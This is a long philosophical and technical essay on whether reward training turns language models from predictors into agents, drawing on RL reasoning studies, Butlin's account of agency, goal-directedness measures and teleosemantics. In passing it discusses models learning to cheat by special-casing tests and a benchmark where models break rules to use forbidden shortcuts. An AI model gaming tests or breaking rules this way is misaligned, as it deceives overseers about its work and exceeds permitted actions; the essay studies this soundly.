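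Nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining text of ordinary models, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models only on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten operations. An answer counted only if every step was right. On problems in that range, reward training improved the share solved in one try but never the share solved at least once in 128 tries. When the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had seen, the 128-try score rose on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model scored almost nothing. Much of the disagreement thus comes from testing on different problems. Competition mathematics is well covered in pretraining, so reward training has less to add there.

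A model can get from one range to the next because gains in accuracy at each step multiply over a long problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model can already do every step, but it solves the whole problem only about once in 27,000 tries, and even 256 tries give it less than a 1% chance. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves the long one 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities as the result of improving old ones until long chains of reasoning succeed.

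It is less clear whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned the functions f and g separately, then learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such gain unless earlier training had included some two-part problems, in which case reward extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both. In programming, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found good transfer to combined tasks, perhaps because joining two pieces of code doesn't require a new method. The last two papers found almost no success on problems that needed a truly different approach.

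Measurements inside the network are also mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in a small model's reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did equally well at all 13 checkpoints, while the model's one-try score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first checkpoint came 200 steps into reward training, so earlier changes would not show up. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning at the first few checkpoints but a clear one by the end.

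Reward by itself seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable, and sometimes to extend them to somewhat harder problems. Larger gains have come with outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of reward training. The models' score with 256 tries per problem rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas plain reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. But a lack of new abilities isn't enough to support the sceptic's view. If a model goes from cheating in 1% of its attempts to cheating in 60%, it has gained no ability, but the change still matters for whether its outputs are selected for their effects.

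### The end state and the route to it

The Bayesian formula describes only the policy that training would reach at its optimum, not the updates that lead there or how the network computes its probabilities. A lookup table, a model simulating someone who cuts corners, and a system that works out what its grader will accept could all implement the same optimal policy π*.

Yue and colleagues' results are the best-known evidence that reward "only reweights", but they also show that real training doesn't reach the reweighted end state the proof describes. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the pretrained model's outputs, so it can't exceed the value of exp(r/β) for a correct answer. Under the formula, every correct solution therefore becomes at least as likely as it was before, and the score at 256 tries can't fall on any training problem. But it fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Those runs had no penalty,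 but the formula's prediction is even stronger without one, because the ideal policy would then solve on the first try every problem it could solve at all. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, the one-try score stayed about the same and the 128-try score dropped further.

Part of the reason is that training uses only a few samples and changes weights that all problems share. A correct solution that doesn't appear among eight attempts can lose probability to one that does. The formula would preserve the proportions between equally rewarded outputs, but in training these proportions shift because outputs that are already more likely are sampled and reinforced more often.

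Many developers have also dropped the penalty. Yue and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of training methods, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero. Dropping it may not matter much, because according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. But developers don't always stop early. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a prolonged run in which the divergence from the reference model sometimes jumped and progress stalled. The developers responded by making the current model the new reference, which reset the penalty to zero.

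Each such reset lets reward multiply the odds again. In the cheating example, a first round that reached its optimum would take the model from 1% to 60%. A second round with the same β, using the 60% model as the reference, would multiply the odds by 148 again and take it to 99.6%. A single round with half the penalty would give the same result. After several resets, the pretrained model is still formally the prior, but it has very little influence on what the trained model does.

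### Inferring actions from success

Suppose training did reach the Bayesian end state. The sceptic's conclusion still wouldn't follow, because updating on success is a way of selecting by effects. Imagine a model that runs its draft before submitting it in 20% of attempts. It passes the tests 60% of the time when it does so and 30% when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attempt included a test run, given that it passed, is

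0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3

The habit rises from 20% to 33% only because of the effect of running the draft, which is the difference between 30% and 60%, so a different effect would have given a different posterior.

Researchers have long used this idea to build systems that plan. A navigation program, for example, can assume that the car arrives by nine and infer which turns it must have taken. This approach is called planning as inference or control as inference. Korbak and colleagues place their result within this approach, which they describe as a formal account of intelligent decision making. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for sequences of states, in the setting of agents. In this literature, inference is one way to compute a choice, so calling a process "inference" doesn't rule out that it involves choice.

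Even a model trained only to predict can be the core of a system that picks actions by their expected results. The online essay *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes how. Engineers train a network to predict records of situations, actions and rewards, including the total reward still to come. At each turn, a program uses the network to predict that total for every available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction.

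A comment on the essay explains how this can go wrong. Sick people go to the doctor more often than healthy people, so a system that picks whatever best predicts good health will avoid the doctor, treating a sign of good health as a cause. Outcome-based training is less prone to this mistake because the model writes the output from the prompt alone, and the grader computes the score from what the model wrote or did. If one kind of output regularly scores higher on the same prompt, the output's effects caused the higher scores.

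Maximising reward and predicting what successful episodes look like can also favour different actions when reward depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to take a careful approach that always earns 0.6 or a gamble that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and β is again 0.2. A predictor that treats reward as evidence about whole episodes gives the careful approach a weight of exp(3), about 20, and the gamble the average of exp(5) and exp(0), about 75. It favours the gamble because lucky gambles are common among high-scoring episodes. Under the penalised objective, the gamble counts at its average reward of 0.5, because the policy controls whether it gambles but not whether it wins. The gamble's weight is then exp(2.5), about 12, so the careful approach is favoured. The simple Bayesian reading is therefore exact only when the output determines the reward, which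 may not be the case when a model works with tools in an unpredictable environment.

### Steps that pay off later

A writer on an AI safety forum suggests looking at intermediate steps to tell predictors from agents. In a game with thousands of moves before any reward, almost every move in a successful policy is instrumental, meaning it is worth making only for what it leads to. Pretraining offers little chance to learn such moves because it scores each prediction immediately against existing text. The model has only a little room to accept a worse prediction now for better ones later. The writer expects reward training that is equivalent to conditioning to leave models with little incentive for instrumental steps, and expects other reward training to encourage them.

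The argument is right that the presence of a reward is not the deciding factor. If engineers trained a pure predictor by reinforcement learning and rewarded only the accuracy of each prediction, they would get roughly the same model as ordinary prediction training produces, but more slowly. If a critic instead scores a long passage as a whole, the model learns to choose early words partly for their effect on how well the later ones can turn out.

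But equivalence to conditioning does not separate prediction from action selection. Conditioning on a passed test raised the rate of running drafts from 20% to 33%, and running a draft is clearly an instrumental step. What the model is conditioned on matters more. A label such as "helpful", attached to existing documents, changes which documents the model imitates, whereas a test result that depends on the model's own earlier commands favours commands that tend to lead to a pass. In reply to a reader, the forum writer accepts much of this, agreeing that prompting or fine-tuning can narrow a predictor until its outputs amount to the pursuit of longer-term goals, and that this should become more apparent as models grow more capable.

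## Whether a history of reward makes an output an action

Even if outcome-based training selects a model's outputs for their effects, that may not be enough to make them actions. Natural selection also favours traits for their effects, yet a heart isn't acting when it pumps blood. Some philosophers have looked for the further requirement in how a system learned its behaviour. This approach suits language models because engineers know far more about how they trained a model than about what goes on inside it.

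### A bird and an image classifier

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought. To explain "governed" without assuming a mind from the start, he proposed three conditions, which Butlin restates. An output of type B is an action if

- internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment,
- the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state, and
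- it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

When a bird sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets, finds the red ones tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. It forms this habit because the state correlates with red pellets. If the state had occurred regardless of pellets, pecking in response to it would rarely have brought food. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

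An ordinary thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer built in the connection. Evolution built a similar connection into the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count towards agency when evolution and design do not. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement thermostats and plants would be agents, and that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. He concedes that a full justification would take more than this.

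His own objection is that the conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it gave each category a probability for a picture, and an algorithm then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. In the trained network, some pattern of activity correlates with pandas and makes the network answer "panda", because training preserved the connections that gave right answers. AlexNet meets all three conditions and has the function of classifying pictures, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

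The same reasoning would apply to a language model that has only been pretrained, since it also learns to respond to features of its input through internal states that correlate with them. If AlexNet's labels are actions, then every token such a model produces is also an action, and reward training can't be what turns predictions into actions.

### Learning what pays off later

To solve this problem, Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that was sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must work to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes. AlexNet does not qualify because its label for one picture has no effect on the next picture, and its training compares each label only with the correct one.

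His main example of an agent is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, training adds to this estimate a fraction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action there, and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later reward.

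Suppose a player has to pick up a key, which scores nothing, and then open a door, which scores 1. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. In the first successful game, the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.5 and the one for picking up the key stays at 0. In the second, picking up the key leads to a situation already worth 0.5, so its estimate rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. The network learns to pick up the key because doing so lets it open the door and score.

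A system can be sensitive to instrumental value without representing what its actions lead to. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and then favours the actions with the highest averages. It never stores which situation comes next. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because the effects of its actions shape those averages. By this minimal standard, Lambert's learning thermostat is presumably an agent too, because turning on the heater changes the temperature it will read next. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, suggests that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something more, which one might reasonably call acting for reasons.

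Some of the systems that Butlin excludes also learn from reward. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among slot-machine levers that pay out at different rates. It learns by trial and error which lever is best, but pulling a lever doesn't change the choices it faces next. Butlin therefore holds that bandit learners are generally not agents. Trying an unfamiliar lever can lead to more reward later, but only because the system has learned about the levers.

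Engineers often stop training a game-playing system once it is good enough and run it with fixed weights from then on. Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent, even though it can no longer learn. On his view, an output is an action because of how it came about, and the frozen system's moves still result from its earlier learning. For the same reason, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

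Suppose that engineers work out the best move in every situation and train a second network on labelled examples to reproduce those moves. This mimic plays just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. It picks up the key because the label for that situation was "pick up the key". The engineers chose that label because the key is useful, but the mimic was trained only to match the label.

Purely pretrained language models fail for a similar reason. During pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect the text it reads next, so it can't learn to use its outputs to influence its later inputs. Its outputs do become inputs when someone uses it to generate text, but training is over by then. Butlin allows that a model might learn to choose a word partly by considering which words could follow, but he argues that this wouldn't be agency if it served only to predict the next word better.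 He thinks a chatbot could act instrumentally if it could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the resulting conversations, and choose its reply accordingly.

### One answer or a thousand tokens

Butlin's 2022 paper mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human approval, but doesn't say whether the model is an agent. That depends on what counts as one output.

The model that writes a median function receives a reward of 1 or 0 from hidden tests. If the whole function is the output, the episode ends when the model finishes writing it. The next prompt comes from a fixed set, regardless of what the model wrote. This is a bandit problem with an enormous number of possible choices, and the model is no more an agent than a system that learns to play slot machines.

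*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) instead describes this kind of training with each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. Each new token extends the text to make the next situation, and a reward model scores the sequence once it is complete. On this description, almost every token matters only for what comes after it. If the model starts its function by sorting the list, a later line can pick out the median by position. Without the sorting, that same line would return the wrong number, so the choice to sort has instrumental value in Butlin's sense.

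The mathematics of the update gives no reason to prefer either description. The update for a whole answer is the sum of the updates for its tokens, so the weights change in the same way whether an engineer treats the answer as one long action or a thousand short ones. It also doesn't matter that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, because Monte Carlo control assigns credit about as crudely and Butlin accepts it.

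How the system runs is a better guide to what counts as a single output. Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output in translation programs that use beam search, which explores several possible sentences internally before committing to one. An ordinary language model has no such stage. Once the program has sampled a token, the model has to continue from a text that contains it. This favours treating each token as an output, especially for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. If such a model checks its code by tracing it line by line on the list 4, 1, 3, 2, and the grader only runs the final code, the written check can earn reward only through its effect on what the model writes afterwards.

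This kind of agency is thin, though. A token's immediate environment is the model's own page, and its effect on that page is certain, so choosing a token is more like doing a sum on paper than acting on the world. One could also argue that Butlin tests for the wrong effects. His test covers only effects on the system's own later inputs, but an output can have other effects. Reward reinforces a bandit learner's choices for what they bring about, and a model that writes a function that passes hidden tests has achieved something even if it receives no further input.

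Training over many tool calls largely avoids the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model in such a system as the policy, which chooses actions using feedback from an environment. A model that runs its draft code, reads the error message, edits a line and submits the result has changed its own later inputs several times before anyone scores it. Those inputs come from a separate computer. The episode has many steps whether each token or each whole command counts as a step, so the model passes Butlin's test either way.

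However, it passes only for dispositions that this training explains, and much of what a language model does comes from pretraining. In the earlier example, reward raised the share of attempts in which the model ran a draft from 20% to 33%, so 20 of every 33 such runs would have happened without the reward. On Butlin's account, a system is more of an agent the more learning explains its behaviour, but the account has no rule for deciding which of the 33 runs are actions. The answer is clearer when reward raises the share of attempts in which a model special-cases the tests from 1% to 60%.

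Butlin returned to language models in a later paper, "The agency in language agents". In the abstract on PhilPeople, he grants that language agents are not obviously agents, since they select outputs by querying a language model. According to a university lecture, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he considers chatbots without fine-tuning borderline cases, because they can adapt to information in the prompt but it is unclear whether they do so systematically enough. He counts chatbots trained on human approval as agents, though their training makes them sensitive to instrumental value only from token to token within a reply, not over a conversation, and so he accepts the token-level description.

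He is more confident about systems with memory. Generative agents are characters in a simulated town, each controlled by a language model with stored goals and memories. They qualify because they can learn from experience which outputs serve their goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, a system designed to evaluate its own attempts and use the results.

The criterion has changed since 2022. In the lecture's summary, a system is sensitive to instrumental value if it responds to information about goals by modifying itself so that it becomes more likely to achieve them through several steps of interaction. A program that stores lessons in a text file could meet this standard without any change to the model's weights. By this standard, a system can become an agent through reward training or by learning to use a memory.

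A system can be an agent without wanting anything. Butlin borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, though he sees no value in doing so. A system that represents a goal and acts on it may be doing no more than this man does. For a system to have desires, Butlin also requires that it use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire them through a process that tends to make them coherent. The generative agents fail the second requirement because their designers fixed their goals.

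### Two models with the same weights

Developers often train one language model on another's outputs, so whether the imitating model's outputs count as actions matters for real systems.

Suppose two models start with identical weights. The first uses tools to attempt a task a hundred times, a program discards the failed attempts, and engineers train both models on the rest by next-token prediction. This is reinforcement learning for the first model, since the update is the policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1, but imitation of another system for the second. Both models receive the same update, so their weights remain identical. If this continues for a thousand rounds, with only the first model attempting the task, the 2022 account implies that the first model's commands are actions and the second's are not, even though the models still have the same weights.

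Butlin has a principled reason to accept this. In a well-known thought experiment, a replica of an adult human forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin thinks the replica would not immediately be an agent, because it has no history of learning. He wants to explain why agents can succeed or fail, and he thinks a history of learning provides the standard. If the first model's command doesn't help to complete the task, it falls short of what reward selected for. The second model's training scored only how well it matched a text, so the model meets that standard if it faithfully reproduces a bug.

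It is hard to say where the history stops, though. Butlin's claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms, and the copy of a language model that answers a user is rarely the one that was trained, because engineers have copied the weights to another machine. If copying a file passes on the history of reward, it is unclear why copying behaviour through text doesn't. A defender could say that a copied file preserves the features that reward selected, as offspring inherit their parents' genes, whereas a model trained on text has to build its features anew, but the two identical models end up with the same features.

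The remaining difference is that the first model generated its own training data. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner notes that a policy's behaviour affects its later training data, but doesn't consider this strong evidence of agency.

Derivative agents can be ruled out without looking at the past. In *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a marionette that moves just as a person would. They deny that it has mental states because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain it. The second model isn't a marionette in this sense, because no person has beliefs about what it will write to a new user, and the first model has none either.

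A model's training history is still useful evidence of how it will behave. Real imitators are only approximate copies, and they may never have practised recovering from their own mistakes, which is why the kart-racing network drove off the track. Two models that behave alike in testing could therefore behave differently elsewhere, and knowing how developers trained them helps to predict where. But what a model will do depends on the dispositions it has, however it acquired them. Imitation can produce quite specific dispositions, and researchers have made models that favour what a grader would rate highly by training them only on text.

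### What the system would do if things were different

Other accounts are based on what a system is disposed to do now. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

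Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, it will go left. It will also go left if the odds for the cheese stay the same but the ice now makes the mouse slip most of the time. An algorithm can use such experiments to identify the mouse's move as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

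Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin about frozen systems. On their account, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. A game-player with fixed weights is generally not an agent either, because it would play differently only after retraining. The training process as a whole is an agent, as is the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Both accounts give training a central role, but Butlin attributes the resulting agency to the trained system, while Kenton and colleagues attribute it to the larger process.

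Unlike DQN, which can't read a note explaining that the left button now moves the player right, a language model can read about a change and may adapt without retraining. For example, if it reads that the tests expect the lower of the two middle values, it may change its code accordingly. To that extent, the definition seems to count it as an agent. But a purely pretrained model might also meet the definition by imitating programmers. Reward training may make a model adapt more reliably, but by this definition it isn't necessary for agency.

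MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the definition depends on how one diagrams the situation. It requires labelling certain variables as mechanisms, meaning settings that fix how other variables behave, but Kenton and colleagues don't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent in one diagram and not in another. The note about the tests raises this difficulty too. One could describe the model as adapting to news of a change in how the world works, or as applying a fixed rule to another part of the prompt.

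Their alternative is a measure. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its behaviour better than chance by assuming that it pursues the outcome with some degree of competence. Suppose that half of all prompts call for the lower middle value and half for the average, that only these two completions are possible, and that a model writes the matching one 90% of the time. The best prediction of this kind gives the matching code a probability of 0.9, for an average log-probability of

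0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325

A random guess gives log 0.5, or −0.693. The model's goal-directedness towards passing the tests is the difference, 0.368. A model that always matched would get the maximum of 0.693. One that always returned the average would pass half the time but score 0, because assuming it was trying to pass wouldn't help anyone predict what it writes.

The two models with identical weights get identical scores because the formula doesn't include history. The drawback is that AlexNet should score highly too. When a network sees a panda and answers "panda", its behavior has the same structure as that of a mouse that sees cheese on the left and goes left, with the correct label in place of the cheese. Butlin expects this kind of problem for any account based only on the moment of choice. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it responds, so he thinks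 the difference between them must be in how they learned. This argument is weaker for language models that reason at length before they act.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the measure. A system that reliably does the opposite of what an outcome requires scores as high as one that reliably achieves it. The score also depends on the situations in which one observes the system, so a goal that predicts its behaviour well in testing may stop doing so elsewhere. And if one can choose the goal freely enough, any language model looks perfectly directed towards the text it produces, so the measure is informative only for outcomes beyond the text.

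*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests for dispositions of this kind in current models. Its tasks give a model tools and a chance to break a rule to help it succeed. Violations were rare. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or necessary, raised the rate more than emphasising the stakes or telling the model that its existence was threatened. A model whose choices depend on the effects of its options should show this pattern. However, sensitivity to a shortcut's usefulness could come from pretraining as well as from reward. The benchmark also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

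### Denials and dimensions

Some philosophers doubt that language models are agents at all. Wong (2025) complains that the literature offers ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but assumes that they can act. Enactivists, who understand minds through the activity of living things, offer a reason to think they can't. A bacterium that fails to avoid a toxin may die, so the toxin is bad for the bacterium itself. A language model isn't destroyed when its code fails a test, and engineers chose the standard it failed to meet. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny on such grounds that language models are autonomous agents, because they neither sustain themselves by their activity nor generate their own goals.

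More reward training would not answer the enactivists' objection, because the goals would still come from someone else. But their objection is about whether anything matters to the model, and a command that deletes a database does the same damage whether or not anything does. Whether training selected that command for its effects is a separate question, which Butlin can pursue while setting aside theories specific to biology.

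Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a more practical doubt about whether systems built on language models can keep coherent goals and adapt across contexts, as people expect agents to do. These systems inherit the models' hallucinations and unpredictability, and users can talk them out of their instructions. Adding memory and tools does not remove these problems. It is also unclear what the agent would be. One abstract on PhilPeople lists several candidates for the mind associated with a language model, including a single running instance and a persona that the model adopts. This is a problem for the view that a history of reward makes an output an action, because reward shaped the weights, while an instance may last no longer than one conversation.

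van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold for agency that the models of the time did not reach, though they saw elements that could lead there. By contrast, Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, understand agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and describe AI development as drawing more and more on systems that have it to some degree.

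Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that a single scale is not enough either, and distinguishes five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it involves | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out some states and avoiding others | Present at least minimally: assuming that a model aims at accurate prediction helps to predict it |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without being set off by someone; relying on learning | Lacking in a chatbot that waits for a prompt |
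| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a human in between | Lacking in a model that only produces text |
| Planning | Linking steps over time; learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Typically follows from reinforcement learning |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Would require evidence of both |

On Dung's view, changes that usually come together affect different dimensions of agency. Tools give a model efficacy even if its weights stay the same, and a program that keeps prompting it gives it something like autonomy. Reward training contributes mainly to planning. Dung would call one system more of an agent than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one, so it might not be possible to rank a pretrained model with tools against a reward-trained model without them.

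Dung takes the planning condition from Butlin but gives a different reason for it. For Dung, learning matters because it makes behaviour flexible, and an account of agency should allow agency to have different origins. If this is right, the two models with identical weights should count as agents to the same degree, since they are equally flexible.

Psychologists also have a test for a more demanding form of goal-directedness. In habitual control, an animal repeats an action because it has learned that the action usually brings a reward. In goal-directed control, the animal represents the outcome, its value and which action leads to it. To distinguish the two, experimenters train an animal to work for a food and then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. If the animal works less before it has had a chance to learn that its work now produces something unpleasant,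 it was acting on the value of the outcome; if it carries on as before, it was acting out of habit. The equivalent test for a language model would be to change the model's representation of what its grader rewards, keep the task the same, and see whether it writes different code.

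## What reward training gives a model's states the function to do

A state inside a network can direct the model towards an outcome only if the state is about that outcome. Philosophers disagree over what makes a brain state, a word or a pattern of network activity about one thing rather than another. Teleosemantics, an influential family of theories, holds that what a state is about depends on its function, which depends on its history. If these theories are right, reward training could change what a model's states are about as well as what the model does.

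### Functions that come from history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait persisted. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas the sound did nothing for them. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say something is wrong with it.

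Teleosemantics applies the same idea to representation. In the version that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) draws from the main theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, has the function of carrying it, and guides behaviour by means of it. Carrying information is mostly a matter of correlation, and correlation alone can't explain how a representation could be mistaken. A frog, for example, snaps at small dark things that fly past, including pellets that someone throws. The brain state that makes it snap persisted in frogs because it led them to flies, so the state represents a fly even when a pellet sets it off, and the frog has then made an error. If the state represented whatever set it off, it would represent both flies and pellets, and the frog could never be mistaken.

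The main theorists explain what a state represents in different ways. Ruth Millikan starts with whatever uses the state. The frog's tongue and stomach can do their job in the normal way only if there is food where the tongue lands, so the state represents food at that spot. Nicholas Shea starts with the task. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, on Shea's account, a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that stabilised the disposition in the past. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the individual's own survival can stabilise a disposition. Snapping became stable because small black flying things tended to be flies, or nutritious, and not because they were small and black, so a frog that catches a black pellet has failed at its task.

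Shea's list includes learning, which matters because language models don't reproduce. Training repeatedly alters one set of weights, which resembles an animal learning more than a species evolving. Some critics think Millikan's theory cannot assign functions to traits that first appear within an individual's lifetime. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that they misunderstand the theory and that it does cover the products of selection within a single life. If learning can confer functions, reward training is a good candidate for doing so, since it strengthens whatever made high-scoring outputs likely.

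### Describing and directing

The frog's state correlates with a fly and also makes the tongue shoot out. Philosophers distinguish a state's descriptive content, which is how things are if the state is correct, from its directive content, which is what the state is supposed to bring about. This is Anscombe's distinction between the detective and the shopper, applied to states inside a system.

Millikan's best-known example is the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. Other bees then fly to that place. The dance has descriptive content because their trip can succeed in the normal way only if there is nectar there. It also has directive content because it has the function of getting them there. A dance at a different angle would describe a different location and direct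 the bees to it. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. She regards them as more primitive than beliefs, which only describe, and desires, which only direct.

David Papineau holds that a desire is satisfied by the result it has the function of producing, and that a belief is true under the condition that would make actions based on it satisfy the agent's desires. For example, the desire for tea has the function of getting tea, and the belief that the tea is in the left-hand cupboard is true if opening that cupboard is a way to get it. As on the action-based theory, what a desire leads someone to do depends partly on what that person believes.

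Philosophers who apply teleosemantics to language models have mostly asked about descriptive content, such as whether a model's state can be about Paris or coconuts. Whether training turns prediction into action selection depends more on directive content. But a state can hardly direct a model towards passing tests if the model's states can only be about text.

### From tokens to facts

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated that worry with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other. The octopus has never come across a coconut in connection with the signal "coconut", so it seems its signals can't be about coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the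 corresponding problem for language models the vector grounding problem, because a network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

Their solution requires a model's states to carry information about the world and to have the function of carrying it. The first condition is easier to meet, because people write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it, if indirectly. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend entirely on what others have said or written, but those thoughts are still about uranium.

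It is harder to show that the states have the right function. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the text. An ultimate function is something the model is supposed to achieve by producing tokens, such as stating truths or solving a problem, and whether the model achieves it can depend on facts about the world.

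In 2023, they argued that human feedback plays the central role in giving models ultimate functions. Raters who rank answers by truthfulness have to consider the facts, and training then favours the states that led to the better answers. A model trained this way acquires the function of producing factually correct statements, so when it produces a false one, it fails by a standard set by its own training. They considered models without such training less obvious candidates for having these functions, though examples in a prompt might provide them temporarily.

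Coelho Mollo and Millière have since put more weight on prediction. A revision from June 2025 has one argument from post-training, the stages after pretraining, and another from pretraining alone. The final article, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. Its abstract keeps the two conditions and concludes that language models can meet both, even without images or a body. Unlike the 2023 abstract, it doesn't mention human feedback. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises the published position in similar terms, saying that direct contact with things is unnecessary and that relations between words are not enough. But human feedback remains important to the argument. In a post about the article on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their "most straightforward argument", and say that they argue "more tentatively"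 that text prediction may sometimes be enough.

According to the 2025 revision, a model trained on human feedback could have states whose function is to track facts even if it often made things up, provided that training favoured those states because they tracked facts.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion by asking what task each stage of training sets. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model would still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer would be wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. The model gives the same answer in either case, so Williams looks to its training to determine the task. Pretraining stabilises probable continuations, and if the most probable continuation is false, its falsehood makes no difference to the training. Training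 on human feedback tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate.

This argument applies at least as well to automatic tests as to human raters. When a program runs a median function on twelve lists, the score depends on what the function returns, regardless of how closely its text resembles code that people have written. The return values are narrow facts about one piece of software, rather than facts about which token usually comes next.

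### Whether prediction is enough

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that pretraining may already be enough to give a model's states the function of tracking the world. Learning to predict text is a kind of selection, and a state that tracks the world can survive it by improving the predictions. This can happen even though the training objective is defined only over tokens, just as natural selection favoured frogs only for leaving offspring and still produced states in them that are about flies.

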